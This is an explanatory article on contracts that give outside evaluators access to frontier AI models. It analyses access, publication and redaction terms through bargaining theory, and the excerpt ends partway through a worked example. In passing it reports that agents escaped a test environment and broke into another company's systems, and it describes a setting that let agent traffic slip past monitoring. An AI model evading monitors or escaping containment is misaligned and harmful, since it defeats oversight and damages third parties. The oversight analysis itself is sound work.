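# Information asymmetry in contracts for external evaluation access to AI models

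## What is traded when an outside evaluator gets access to an AI model

In an external evaluation, an outside organisation tests an AI model or reviews the safety practices of the developer, the company that built it. The developer decides who may examine the model. The evaluator may be a nonprofit, a commercial firm or a government institute. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) distinguishes three forms of this work: outside teams use their own methods to test for a risk such as cyberattack or deception, outside reviewers assess the methods behind the developer's own tests, and subject experts try the model on tasks from their field.

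Until recently, most evaluators saw little beyond the model itself, which they sent requests through an API, the interface that customers' software also uses. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes a newer arrangement, the embedded assessment, in which evaluators get roughly an employee's access to internal systems, staff and documents, usually in the developer's offices. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, carried out the first one in March 2026. One of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses to monitor the AI agents working inside the company. In October 2026, METR reported a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI.

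External evaluation of AI models remains largely voluntary, so an evaluator needs the developer's consent, and the two sides agree on terms by contract. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) notes that developers typically write these contracts case by case and that the public rarely sees the terms. Each side enters the negotiation knowing things the other does not, and economists have long studied how such private knowledge can prevent a sale that would have benefited both buyer and seller. In an evaluation contract, the two sides trade permission to examine the model, along with a number of rights over what happens afterward.

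### The rights in the contract

Access means everything the evaluator is allowed to use, which may be only a finished model behind an API. Deeper access can include checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training), versions without safeguards, the model's written reasoning, agent logs, incident reports and the live monitoring systems. Before releasing GPT-5, for example, OpenAI let outside cybersecurity and biosecurity teams test the model with and without its safety mitigations. Charnock and colleagues recommend giving evaluators the same access as employees who do similar risk work, plus a procedure for requesting more, because an evaluator cannot list in advance everything it will need.

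The right to interview staff is separate from other access rights. People who run a safety system know things that nobody has written down, and an evaluator can compare their experience with the official account. The developer loses some control over what its staff disclose.

The evaluator may be allowed to publish nothing, a bare statement that a review took place, a summary, or a detailed report with the supporting evidence. A contract may also contain an exit clause, which lets the developer block publication of the findings altogether. Redaction is narrower, since the developer can only have particular material removed from the report. Charnock and colleagues would allow this for sensitive information but not for findings that are merely unfavourable. This distinction is hard to apply in practice because what developers regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an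 outsider needs to judge a model's risk, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Agreements differ on who makes the final decision. Anthropic's October 2026 arrangement with METR permits narrow redactions but no veto, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

Payment may be in cash or in kind, for instance as free use of the model.

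Two further rights concern repair. A cure period gives the developer time to fix a reported problem before the evaluator publishes it, but does not oblige the developer to fix it. A power to require fixes is the evaluator's contractual right to make the developer correct what the evaluator found. During METR's first embedded assessment, Anthropic took less than 24 hours to fix one bug METR had identified, which had left some agent activity unmonitored. But METR's public report describes no formal procedure that would have applied if Anthropic had declined. Charnock and colleagues propose leaving the power to require fixes with others and letting the evaluator escalate problems, first to a senior employee responsible for safety, then to the board or a similar body and, in exceptional cases, to government.

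### What each side knows and the other does not

The developer knows roughly what its secrets are worth and how much harm a leak would do. Its secrets include documents, research plans and tacit knowledge, such as how its engineers approach a security problem, which a visitor might pick up by overhearing a conversation. Anthropic and OpenAI have worried that evaluators inside their offices could take such knowledge to rivals, according to Reuters. An evaluator can see that a developer is worried but has no good way to tell how much, and a developer that wants a higher price or a narrower scope has an incentive to exaggerate.

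The same goes for staff time and delay. Staff have to vet and escort visitors, issue laptops and review documents. Attacking a live monitoring system can set off false alerts, and an unannounced visit might force the developer to pause a large training run. Other kinds of access are less disruptive. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators can test checkpoints while training continues, without holding up a release. Only the developer knows its schedule well enough to say whether access would cause a delay.

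The developer also knows more about the model's flaws, since it has its own test results and incident logs, but its knowledge is incomplete. At Anthropic, METR discovered that changing a single software setting would relabel an agent's traffic and route it around the monitoring entirely, a weakness that Anthropic had not known about. This matters for bargaining theory because a flaw that neither side knows about is a shared uncertainty and gives neither an advantage. If the developer knows about or suspects a flaw, that is private information, which makes exposure more damaging to the developer and probably makes the review more valuable to the evaluator.

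The evaluator, in turn, knows its own skill and how hard it intends to work. A developer can read the evaluator's past reports, but a clean result might come from a sound system or from a weak test. The evaluator also knows what access is worth to it. Few organisations are qualified for embedded work, and those that take it on may have to pull staff from other evaluations and from research. An evaluator that has no better use for its staff, or whose reputation depends on getting access, has reason to keep that from the developer.

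An evaluator's private knowledge about its security is less about its written controls than about how closely its staff follow them. In February 2026, METR (2026) described how it protects confidential information, using six levels of sensitivity, animal codenames for unreleased models, and access only for the researchers on the project. The following month, attackers stole an API key from a server that one researcher was running on a personal basis, and they used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. METR (2026), which disclosed the theft in August, said its staff did not notice the surge because they were used to heavy and erratic traffic. The key gave access only to public models, and METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information, either then or in a second campaign in May. But no developer could have learned of the security gap from the February account, and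 METR itself had not noticed it.

Economists distinguish hidden characteristics from hidden actions. A hidden characteristic is a fact about a party that already holds when the two sides sign. A party's "type" is the set of such facts that are relevant to the deal. A hidden action is something a party does after signing that the other cannot observe.

| | Hidden characteristics (before signing) | Hidden actions (after signing) |
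|---|---|---|
| Developer | Value of its secrets, cost of staff time and delay, flaws it knows of | Completeness of the records it hands over, candour of its staff, readiness to grant further access |
| Evaluator | Skill, existing security, value it places on access | Effort, care with confidential material |

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A well-designed choice of contracts can sometimes lead a party to reveal its type before it signs. But no agreement made at that point will reveal whether an evaluator later cuts corners, so someone has to check the work or attach consequences to it. *Machine Learning Model Trading with Verification under Information Asymmetry* (2026) analyses a hidden action in a related market, the sale of trained models. When checking a delivered model costs the buyer more than it is worth, the buyer does not check, and the seller always delivers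 the lowest quality. An evaluator that cannot tell whether a set of logs is complete is in much the same position as that buyer.

### A simple model of the bargain

The bilateral trade model is the standard tool for studying hidden characteristics. In *(Almost) Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (2016), a seller owns one indivisible item, a buyer may want it, and each privately knows what the item is worth to them.

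A narrow search found no paper that applies the theorems about this model to evaluation access. The study of model sales comes closest. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) cites the main theorem, but only as background to experiments in which AI agents haggle over a price. Applying the theory to evaluation contracts is therefore an inference rather than a published result. It assumes that there is one developer and one evaluator, and that the contract offers a fixed package of rights, which the developer grants whole or refuses. It also assumes that both sides care about money equally and have enough of it, and that each side's payoff depends only on its own type, a condition economists call private values. A known flaw in the AI model would break this last condition because it matters to both sides.

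Let *v* be the value of access to the evaluator, after it has subtracted its own cost of doing the work. Let *c* be the developer's net cost, that is, the expected cost of leaks, staff time, delay and embarrassing findings, minus whatever the developer gains from the review. Trade is worthwhile when

*v* ≥ *c*.

Let *p* be the payment from evaluator to developer. The evaluator gains *v* − *p* and the developer gains *p* − *c*. Their combined gain is *v* − *c* whatever the payment is, so *p* only determines how they split it.

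*c* need not be positive, because a review can find a weakness before it causes an incident and can supply evidence for reports that the law requires. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI afterwards wrote that it had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". A few weeks of staff time seems a small burden compared with an incident on that scale.

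Suppose a review would save the developer $400,000 in expected incidents and cost it $150,000 in staff time and leak risk. Then *c* is −$250,000, so the developer would pay up to $250,000 for the review. Suppose also that the evaluator values what it would learn at $100,000 but must spend $200,000 on staff. Then *v* is −$100,000, and the evaluator will not work for free. Trade is worthwhile because *v* is greater than *c*. Any payment between $100,000 and $250,000 from the developer to the evaluator leaves both better off, and *p* is negative because the developer is the one paying.

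Developers often pay evaluators. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in cash or subsidised model use, and states that no payment depends on the results. The credits that thieves took from METR were a payment in kind, since the models' developer had granted them for free. Such payments do not change the algebra as long as they do not affect the findings. If the developer's money softens a report or makes readers trust it less, *v* and *c* change with the price. Some assessors decline OpenAI's money. An evaluator with that policy could not accept the deal in the example unless a donor covered its staff costs.

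### Four tests for a contract

Four terms from contract theory recur below. To keep the signs simple, suppose an evaluator values a review at $300,000 and would pay for it, and the developer's net cost could be anywhere from $100,000 to $400,000.

Trade is efficient if the developer grants access exactly when *v* is at least *c*. *Single-Sample Bilateral Trade with a Broker* (2026) uses the same benchmark for ordinary goods. Here, the developer should grant access at any cost up to $300,000 and refuse above that, so an efficient contract will sometimes produce a refusal.

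A contract is incentive compatible if each party does best by reporting its private information truthfully. Suppose the evaluator promises to reimburse whatever cost the developer reports, up to $300,000. A developer with a true cost of $200,000 will report close to $300,000, so the contract is not incentive compatible. A fixed fee of $250,000 would be, because the developer receives the same amount whatever it reports.

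The participation constraint holds if no party expects to do worse by signing than by walking away. At the fixed fee of $250,000, a developer with a cost of $260,000 walks away, even though the deal would have created $40,000 of value. Ticong (2026) reported an actual refusal in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. In September 2026, Anthropic declined to let the UK AI Security Institute, a government evaluator, test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. An outsider cannot infer the developer's cost from such a refusal, because the cost may have been high or the developer may have been holding out for better terms.

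Budget balance means that one party receives exactly what the other pays, with no outside money. If a foundation added $20,000 to the fixed fee, the $260,000 developer's deal would go through, but the arrangement would no longer be budget balanced.

The four tests are easy to pass one at a time but hard to pass together. *Non-Excludable Bilateral Trade Between Groups* (2023) concludes from a 1983 theorem that full efficiency would require forcing someone to reveal their value, forcing someone to take part, or subsidising the trade.

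### The interest of everyone else

The model's largest omission is the public. Users, insurers, governments and other companies bear much of the risk from advanced AI and, as Brundage and colleagues stress, have little ability to scrutinise it. Hugging Face, for example, was not a party to any negotiation over the testing of OpenAI's agents. Suppose a review is worth $100,000 to the evaluator, costs the developer $150,000 and would spare third parties $400,000 of expected harm. The two parties will not sign, and their refusal is efficient by the definition above, even though it leaves society as a whole $350,000 worse off.

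The gap can also arise in a deal that goes ahead. The parties may agree on a summary when other developers could have learned from a detailed report how to find the same weakness. A nonprofit evaluator narrows the gap to the extent that it counts the public's benefit in its own *v*, though it can hardly bid more than its donors have given it. More disclosure does not always benefit the public, since a detailed report can expose a vulnerability to attackers before anyone has repaired it. For most reviews, though, leaving out the public's benefit means that developer and evaluator will agree to less scrutiny than the public would choose, even if neither hides anything from the other.

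## The terms agreed between AI companies and evaluators in 2025 and 2026

Evaluation contracts are usually secret, but in November 2025 OpenAI published excerpts from its own, which gave it close control over what an evaluator could publish. In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI and Anthropic both promised outsiders much more freedom, and by mid-November each had signed new agreements. Evaluators can now see and disclose more than before, especially METR in its work with Anthropic. No known agreement lets an evaluator require fixes.

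### OpenAI's contract excerpts of November 2025

The excerpts come from OpenAI's contracts with organisations that tested its models before release. An evaluator may use its results for research, teaching and academic publication, but not commercially. It may not disclose OpenAI's confidential information without written permission, and it must submit every publication to OpenAI for written approval.

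As worded, the approval clause lets OpenAI block a report for any reason, including disliking its conclusions. OpenAI said that it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the clause does not limit it to those grounds. OpenAI approved METR's report on GPT-5 and a report on an earlier model, o1, by Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models work against their developers. The public cannot tell whether OpenAI has rejected any reports, because it sees only the approved ones.

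"Confidential Information" covers anything about OpenAI's business, technology or research that the evaluator learns during the work. It also covers the evaluator's own work product and the terms of the contract, so the evaluator cannot tell its readers what it agreed to without OpenAI's consent. The usual exceptions apply to information that is already public, that the evaluator already had, or that it lawfully got from somebody else. If a law or court order requires disclosure, the evaluator must try to minimize it and let OpenAI take part in the proceedings.

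These restrictions loosen when OpenAI releases a model, but they do not end. Under one excerpt, a model's outputs are confidential if OpenAI has not released the model by the evaluator's proposed publication date. Another excerpt exempts results from generally available versions, but expressly not results from any other version. An evaluator that had tested a model without its safeguards would therefore still need approval after the launch, because the public never gets that version. Under the same excerpt, other information stops being confidential after two years unless it is a trade secret. The excerpts call the evaluator "Supplier" in some places and "Researcher" in others, which suggests that OpenAI drew them from different contracts and that perhaps no single evaluator signed all of them.

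OpenAI's offer to pay every assessor, and its promise never to make payment depend on results, also applied to these contracts. The promise covers the current job but not OpenAI's choice of whom to hire for the next one.

Nothing in the excerpts requires OpenAI to act on a finding, though it has sometimes done so. When outside reviewers commented on its methods for estimating the risks of gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI recorded which recommendations it adopted and why it rejected the others.

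### Summer pilots and September promises

In summer 2026 OpenAI gave evaluators much more access but tightly restricted what they could disclose. METR ran an exercise there from 21 July to 11 August, for which it and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's monitoring system. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the two had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. They had an escort on site and worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report. METR and Redwood agreed to give the public only a broad summary, which OpenAI could redact, and they could not independently disclose the redactions.

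Another team, made up of two METR staff and a researcher from a second nonprofit, investigated the Hugging Face break-in. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the team had two days on site at first, and that two further invitations brought the total to six. The team had so much material that it had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement it rated significantly worse than human researchers'. Time on site is therefore an access term too, since permission to read thousands of documents is of little use to a team with only a week to read them.

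The break-in also led to public promises. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in September that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later, Reuters reported. Anthropic also pledged to embed evaluators with employee-level access. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded by promising evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

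None of these promises was a contract, and evaluators soon set out what they thought the contracts should contain. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) is an open letter of 18 September with more than 100 signatories. They include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, but also staff of METR, Transluce and SecureBio, three evaluators that have since announced agreements with OpenAI or Anthropic. The letter is therefore partly a statement of one side's bargaining position. It contains five conditions:

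1. Evaluators should be independent. No developer should own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or pay them according to what they find, and they should have full editorial control.
2. Developers should embed several organisations with different expertise and let them report where they disagree.
3. Evaluators should be able to describe their methods, findings, access and contract terms, and to speak directly to the developer's board. Redactions should have a time limit and protect only intellectual property, customer data, privacy, security or public safety.
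4. Evaluators should have protection against retaliation for unflattering findings, including lawsuits and the loss of funding.
5. Evaluators should have the same access as the developer's highly privileged employees, apart from sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties, and should be able to talk to staff one to one.

The signatories accept redaction for intellectual property, the reason developers and evaluators have disputed most, but they want it to be temporary and narrow. They do not ask for the power to require fixes. Their fourth condition addresses the weakness in OpenAI's promise about payment. Even if an evaluator's current fee is safe, it has a reason to soften a harsh report if it expects to lose its funding afterwards.

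The letter's example of how to codify such conditions is AEF-1 (*Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*), a standard that the AI Evaluator Forum had already issued. The Forum cites work by Transluce, METR and SecureBio as early adoption of the standard. AEF-1 remains voluntary, and a developer that dislikes a condition can look for an evaluator that does not insist on it.

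### The dispute over publication and Anthropic's three tiers

The negotiations that followed were harder than the September statements suggested. On 13 October Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared for their trade secrets, so the parties were discussing whether company employees should watch the embedded teams at work, and whether to bar an evaluator embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

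Both measures would protect secrets but somewhat weaken the evaluation. Staff are likely to speak less freely with a colleague in the room. A ban on working for two developers at once would shrink an already small pool of qualified evaluators and make each evaluator more dependent on a single developer.

Two days later, Reuters, in a report carried by NDTV, cited a person familiar with the matter as saying that Anthropic had softened its position. In between, on 14 October, METR had published its own proposal, which asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

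On 15 October Anthropic announced its agreement with METR, along with a plan to sort evaluators into three tiers. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge publicly. METR is in the third tier, where evaluators have similar publication rights and also get employee-like access.

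Six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. NDTV lists customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture as off limits. A shorter Reuters dispatch, published by CNA, gives nearly the same categories as grounds for redaction. The difference matters to METR because an evaluator must have read a document to judge whether removing it distorts the report. Otherwise, it can report only that something was out of reach.

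Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions. METR can publicly question a redaction as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic withheld. Anthropic makes the final decision on each redaction, and its main reason to use that power sparingly is that METR can say publicly that it disagrees.

SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, has much weaker terms. It is in the first tier and is reviewing only the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the risk report that Anthropic issued in August. It needs approval to publish, as OpenAI's evaluators did in 2025. Anthropic has said that it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review. Anthropic is also working on a partnership with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, and is in talks with Hugging Face.

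### OpenAI's four agreements of November 2026

On 16 November OpenAI announced pilots with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company's general description of the terms, under which assessors receive model checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and documents, and talk with the responsible staff, "based on what each evaluation needs". The four agreements differ a good deal in what they include.

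Of the agreements with a known duration, Apollo Research's with OpenAI is the longest. Six Apollo researchers will work inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), to find out whether models try to subvert the mechanisms that keep them under control. They can examine relevant code and datasets, read the results of training runs and send queries to intermediate checkpoints. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that this access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property, but not merely because the information is unfavourable.

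METR is planning two assessments. The first will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. According to OpenAI's description of the terms, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, METR can sample checkpoints from the run, read records of the model's behaviour and of the monitoring, and set its own priorities within those limits. The second assessment would test OpenAI's monitoring more broadly than the summer exercise did, but the parties had not yet agreed on its scope.

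Transluce's agreement is the best documented. Transluce staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI, starting in early December, to review the company's own tests of whether models deceive or manipulate. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, they will have access to a handful of models (including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally), the models' raw written reasoning, selected tests, many transcripts from earlier runs, and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. Transluce can request more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will then publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. The two parties plan a broader assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027.

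Goodfire's role is closer to technical consulting than to outside review. It specialises in interpretability, the study of how models work internally, and will use its tools to monitor training runs and correct unwanted behaviour. It will publish some of what it learns, but the main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

#### Conversations with staff

OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest names. If an employee who is not on the list approaches the assessors, the assessors must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation, Boise State Public Radio reports. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) adds that Apollo must route any follow-up on confidential matters through OpenAI.

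Another clause bars Apollo from publishing information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it by other means. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The clause protects OpenAI from having a mistaken or disgruntled employee's remark published in a report. It also means that a problem known only from interviews becomes public only if OpenAI confirms it. When OpenAI reviews a claim, it may be able to work out which employee made it, which gives employees a reason to be careful about what they say.

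Each member of Transluce's team needs OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

#### Disputes and conflicts of interest

If Transluce objects to a redaction or a refusal of access, it goes first to its contact at OpenAI, then to the company's executives and the Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also approach the committee directly. This process is close to the one Charnock and colleagues recommend, but it has no step outside OpenAI's own governance, such as an appeal to a government body or an arbitrator.

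OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also lists protocols for conflict disclosures and cool-off periods. A cool-off period normally bars people from certain work for a while after an engagement ends. Here it would address the developers' fear that an evaluator might go straight from one company to a rival.

#### Publication

OpenAI no longer claims the general right, found in the 2025 excerpts, to approve what these assessors publish. Apollo will issue two reports with its own conclusions. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and a reader's ability to check them. It can also describe the conditions it worked under, which would have been confidential under the 2025 wording.

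Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of "intellectual property and other non-public information". Nearly everything an embedded assessor sees is non-public, so OpenAI can request extensive redactions. Transluce mentions no rule in its announcement against removing material because it is unfavourable, though it can disclose that redactions meaningfully affected its conclusions.

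It also may not publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The board's Safety and Security Committee will receive the complete report, but the public will not learn about a problem in an internal model, even if it is the most serious one found.

### The agreements side by side

A dash in the table marks a term that the public accounts named in this section do not give.

| Agreement | Access | Publication | Redaction | Payment | Duration | Fixing problems |
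|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, excerpts of November 2025 | Models before release; deeper access where a test needs it | Only with written approval | Within OpenAI's approval right | Offered to all; never depends on results | – | No duty in the excerpts |
| OpenAI with METR and Redwood, July to August 2026 | Internal code, documents and some staff | Broad summary | Allowed; evaluators could not disclose it independently | – | Three weeks | OpenAI reported patches; evaluators had not verified them |
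| Anthropic with METR (third tier) | Similar to internal risk assessment teams | No approval needed | Narrow; METR may question it in public | – | – | – |
| Anthropic with SecureBio (first tier) | Review of one chapter of a risk report | Only with approval | – | – | – | – |
| OpenAI with Apollo | Agreed claims, models and periods; selected staff | Two reports | Confidential information, but not because it is unfavourable | – | Four months | Disclosure period |
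| OpenAI with METR, November 2026 | One large training run; second assessment undecided | After redaction | Confidential information | – | – | Disclosure period |
| OpenAI with Transluce | A handful of models, selected tests and safety documents | Own report, with nothing on internal-only models | Intellectual property and other non-public information | None; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace | Six weeks | Disclosure period |
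| OpenAI with Goodfire | Internal models and training runs | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; some public findings | Confidential information | – | – | Disclosure period |

The column on fixing problems contains the least. The disclosure periods in OpenAI's November protocols serve as cure periods. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, which AEF-1 requires it to have, shows how an evaluator may apply such a period. The policy distinguishes security vulnerabilities from behavioural flaws, which include most problems with how a model behaves. A security vulnerability is reproducible, could soon help an attacker do concrete harm and has a feasible technical fix. Transluce gives the developer advance notice of these vulnerabilities, much as security researchers do for software bugs.

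A cure period acts as a kind of deadline for the developer, because the finding will become public whether or not the developer has fixed the flaw. The threat of publication is weaker if the developer can redact the finding, and there is no such threat for flaws in internal-only models, because Transluce cannot publish about them.

An evaluator also has to be able to check the developer's fixes. After the summer exercise, OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its live safeguards. The two organisations published this assurance and said that they had not verified it. None of the known agreements gives evaluators a right to retest, which would have allowed this verification.

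### Whether the pilots match Altman's pledge

Researchers soon compared the November terms with the promise of "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that the assessors' scopes were very narrow and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack, the messaging service where staff discuss their work, whereas an employee would normally have both kinds of access.

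Transluce wrote in its announcement that its access "is not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access". Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued in September that meaningful outside testing requires access equivalent to an employee's. Seven weeks later, Apollo announced a pilot with selected staff and agreed questions, which it called a first step. METR also got less than it had asked for. It had proposed a broad survey of misbehaviour, but the agreed work was a study of one training run, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this scope was "less expansive" than METR's proposal.

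Mother Jones objected that OpenAI had the final say over much of what the assessors would investigate and gave each of them different terms. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, as the article discloses. Different tasks call for different access, so the variation alone is weak evidence of a problem. None of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, as thezvi points out, and this is a more serious gap. METR's agreement with Anthropic does cover Anthropic's practices.

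Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed were also critical. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for outside evaluators during the Hugging Face investigation. He called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise" and said the company was quietly retreating from it. Another, Mikita Balesni, recalled hearing evaluators negotiate over small improvements in access and asking colleagues why this was necessary given Altman's public commitment. Dismissed employees are not neutral witnesses, but both were in a position to observe the negotiations they describe. OpenAI's stated reason for dismissing all three was that they had shared information improperly in an outside safety collaboration. thezvi suggests that the dismissals, justified or not, may make other employees wary of talking to assessors.

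OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and can request official statements about things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI also presented the pilots as support for its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which it agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. That commitment is less demanding than Altman's pledge, and the pilots may well meet it.

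The lack of standards is a fair reason to start cautiously, but it does not explain why OpenAI's terms had to be narrower than those METR had obtained from Anthropic a month earlier, when no standard existed either. However, Anthropic has so far given such access to only one evaluator, while OpenAI has opened selected systems to four. thezvi concludes that OpenAI has not kept the promise, but still welcomes the pilots as valuable, voluntary work with credible partners.

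### Who pays, and what remains secret

Transluce and its staff take no money from OpenAI for the pilot, but OpenAI pays for the computing and provides devices and a workspace. This removes the fee as a source of influence, but Transluce, a nonprofit, must fund its salaries from elsewhere. METR and SecureBio are also nonprofits, though that does not by itself rule out payment from a developer. METR has accepted free use of models, including the credits that were stolen.

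Goodfire is in the most difficult position. thezvi cites a report in The Information, a technology news site, that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. An evaluator would have trouble meeting the first condition in the AI Evaluator Forum's letter if its client had tried to buy it and its work mainly served that client's researchers.

A search of the announcements and press coverage found no budget figures for any of these evaluators and no fee for any of the 2026 agreements. It also found nothing on what an evaluator would owe if it leaked a secret, or on the grounds for either side to end an agreement early. These terms affect the bargain as much as the published ones do. For example, a nonprofit facing unlimited liability for a leak might reasonably refuse access that it would otherwise value highly.

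Secrecy has nevertheless eased since 2025. Apollo and Transluce can describe the conditions under which they work, and METR has said that its report on Anthropic will set out its scope, access and limitations. But most of what they disclose is in summary form, and the excerpts of November 2025 are still the main source of contract wording. An evaluator negotiating its first agreement can therefore learn roughly what METR or Apollo may publish, but not what they gave up for the right to publish it.

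## Private costs and values: why a worthwhile access deal can fail

An evaluator that does not know what METR or Apollo gave up to get their access terms has to guess how much a developer minds granting access, and the developer has to guess how badly the evaluator wants it. Each may get better terms by misstating its position. Sometimes both exaggerate too much and lose a deal that would have benefited them. In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that, under fairly general conditions, no contract or bargaining procedure can guarantee that such deals are never lost.

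### What the theorem assumes

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, study one seller and one buyer. In an access deal the developer is the seller, with net cost *c*, and the evaluator is the buyer, with value *v*. Put in these terms, the theorem rests on seven assumptions:

1. The parties trade one indivisible good, here a fixed package of access.
2. Each party knows its own figure, and values are private.
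3. The two figures are independent. A high *v* is no clue to *c*, and all that either party knows about the other's figure is how likely each amount is.
4. Each figure can fall anywhere within a range, and the two ranges overlap, so nobody can be sure in advance whether a deal is worthwhile.
5. Both parties are risk neutral, which means that they care only about their average gain, and a dollar is worth the same to them however many they have.
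6. Participation is voluntary, and each party decides whether to join after learning its own figure.
7. The budget balances.

Under these assumptions, no procedure can be efficient, meaning that it leads to a deal exactly when *v* is at least *c*, while also satisfying incentive compatibility, the participation constraint and budget balance.

The result applies to haggling, sealed bids and mediation alike because of the revelation principle. For any bargaining procedure, a neutral mediator could ask each party for its true figure and then play the strategy that the party would have used. Neither party would gain by lying, since a lie would only make the mediator play a strategy that the party had already rejected as worse. A procedure in which both sides tell the truth can therefore reach any outcome that bargaining can. If no truthful procedure is efficient, then no bargaining procedure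 is efficient either.

### Why honesty costs more than the deal yields

Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere (2000), in *Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, start their version of the proof with a contract that gives neither party a reason to lie. Both parties report their figures to a mediator. If the reported *v* is at least the reported *c*, the deal goes ahead, the developer receives *v*, and the evaluator pays *c*.

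The developer's report affects only whether there is a deal, not how much the developer receives. If the developer overstates its cost, it risks losing a deal that would have paid more than its true cost. If it understates its cost, it risks a deal that pays less than its true cost. Its best strategy is therefore to report its true cost, whatever the evaluator reports. The same reasoning applies to the evaluator.

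The evaluator's payment does not cover what the developer receives. If *v* is $300,000 and *c* is $200,000, the developer receives $300,000 while the evaluator pays only $200,000. Each party gains $100,000, but the deal creates only $100,000 of surplus in total, so someone else has to supply the other $100,000.

A cleverer payment rule would not avoid this, because keeping developers honest about their costs leaves very little freedom in setting payments. Suppose one developer's cost is $200,000, another's is $201,000, and either would have about a 60% chance of a deal. If the first developer pretended to be the second, it would get the second's payments while bearing $1,000 less in cost whenever a deal went through, an advantage of about $600 on average. To keep the first developer honest, the contract must leave it at least that much better off than the second. The second developer could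 also pretend to be the first, and preventing that limits the first developer's advantage to almost the same amount.

An efficient contract determines the chance of a deal at every level of cost, so it also determines how much better off each type must be than the next. The designer can then choose only a flat entry fee for each party, which does not depend on that party's report. The participation constraint limits each fee to what the party's worst-off type expects to gain. The worst-off types are the developer with the highest possible cost and the evaluator with the lowest possible value. When the ranges of cost and value overlap, the two fees together cannot cover the missing money.

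Myerson and Satterthwaite also calculate the shortfall. Let *F*(*t*) be the probability that the developer's cost is at most *t*, and *G*(*t*) the probability that the evaluator's value is at most *t*. The smallest outside subsidy that makes efficient trade possible is

∫ *F*(*t*) [1 − *G*(*t*)] d*t*,

where *t* runs from the lowest possible *v* to the highest possible *c*. The expression inside the integral is the probability that both parties would accept a fixed price of *t*. With overlapping ranges, there are always some prices in this interval that both might accept, so the subsidy is always greater than zero.

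### A worked example

Suppose that *v* and *c* can each be anything between 0 and 1, with every amount equally likely. One unit might stand for $400,000.

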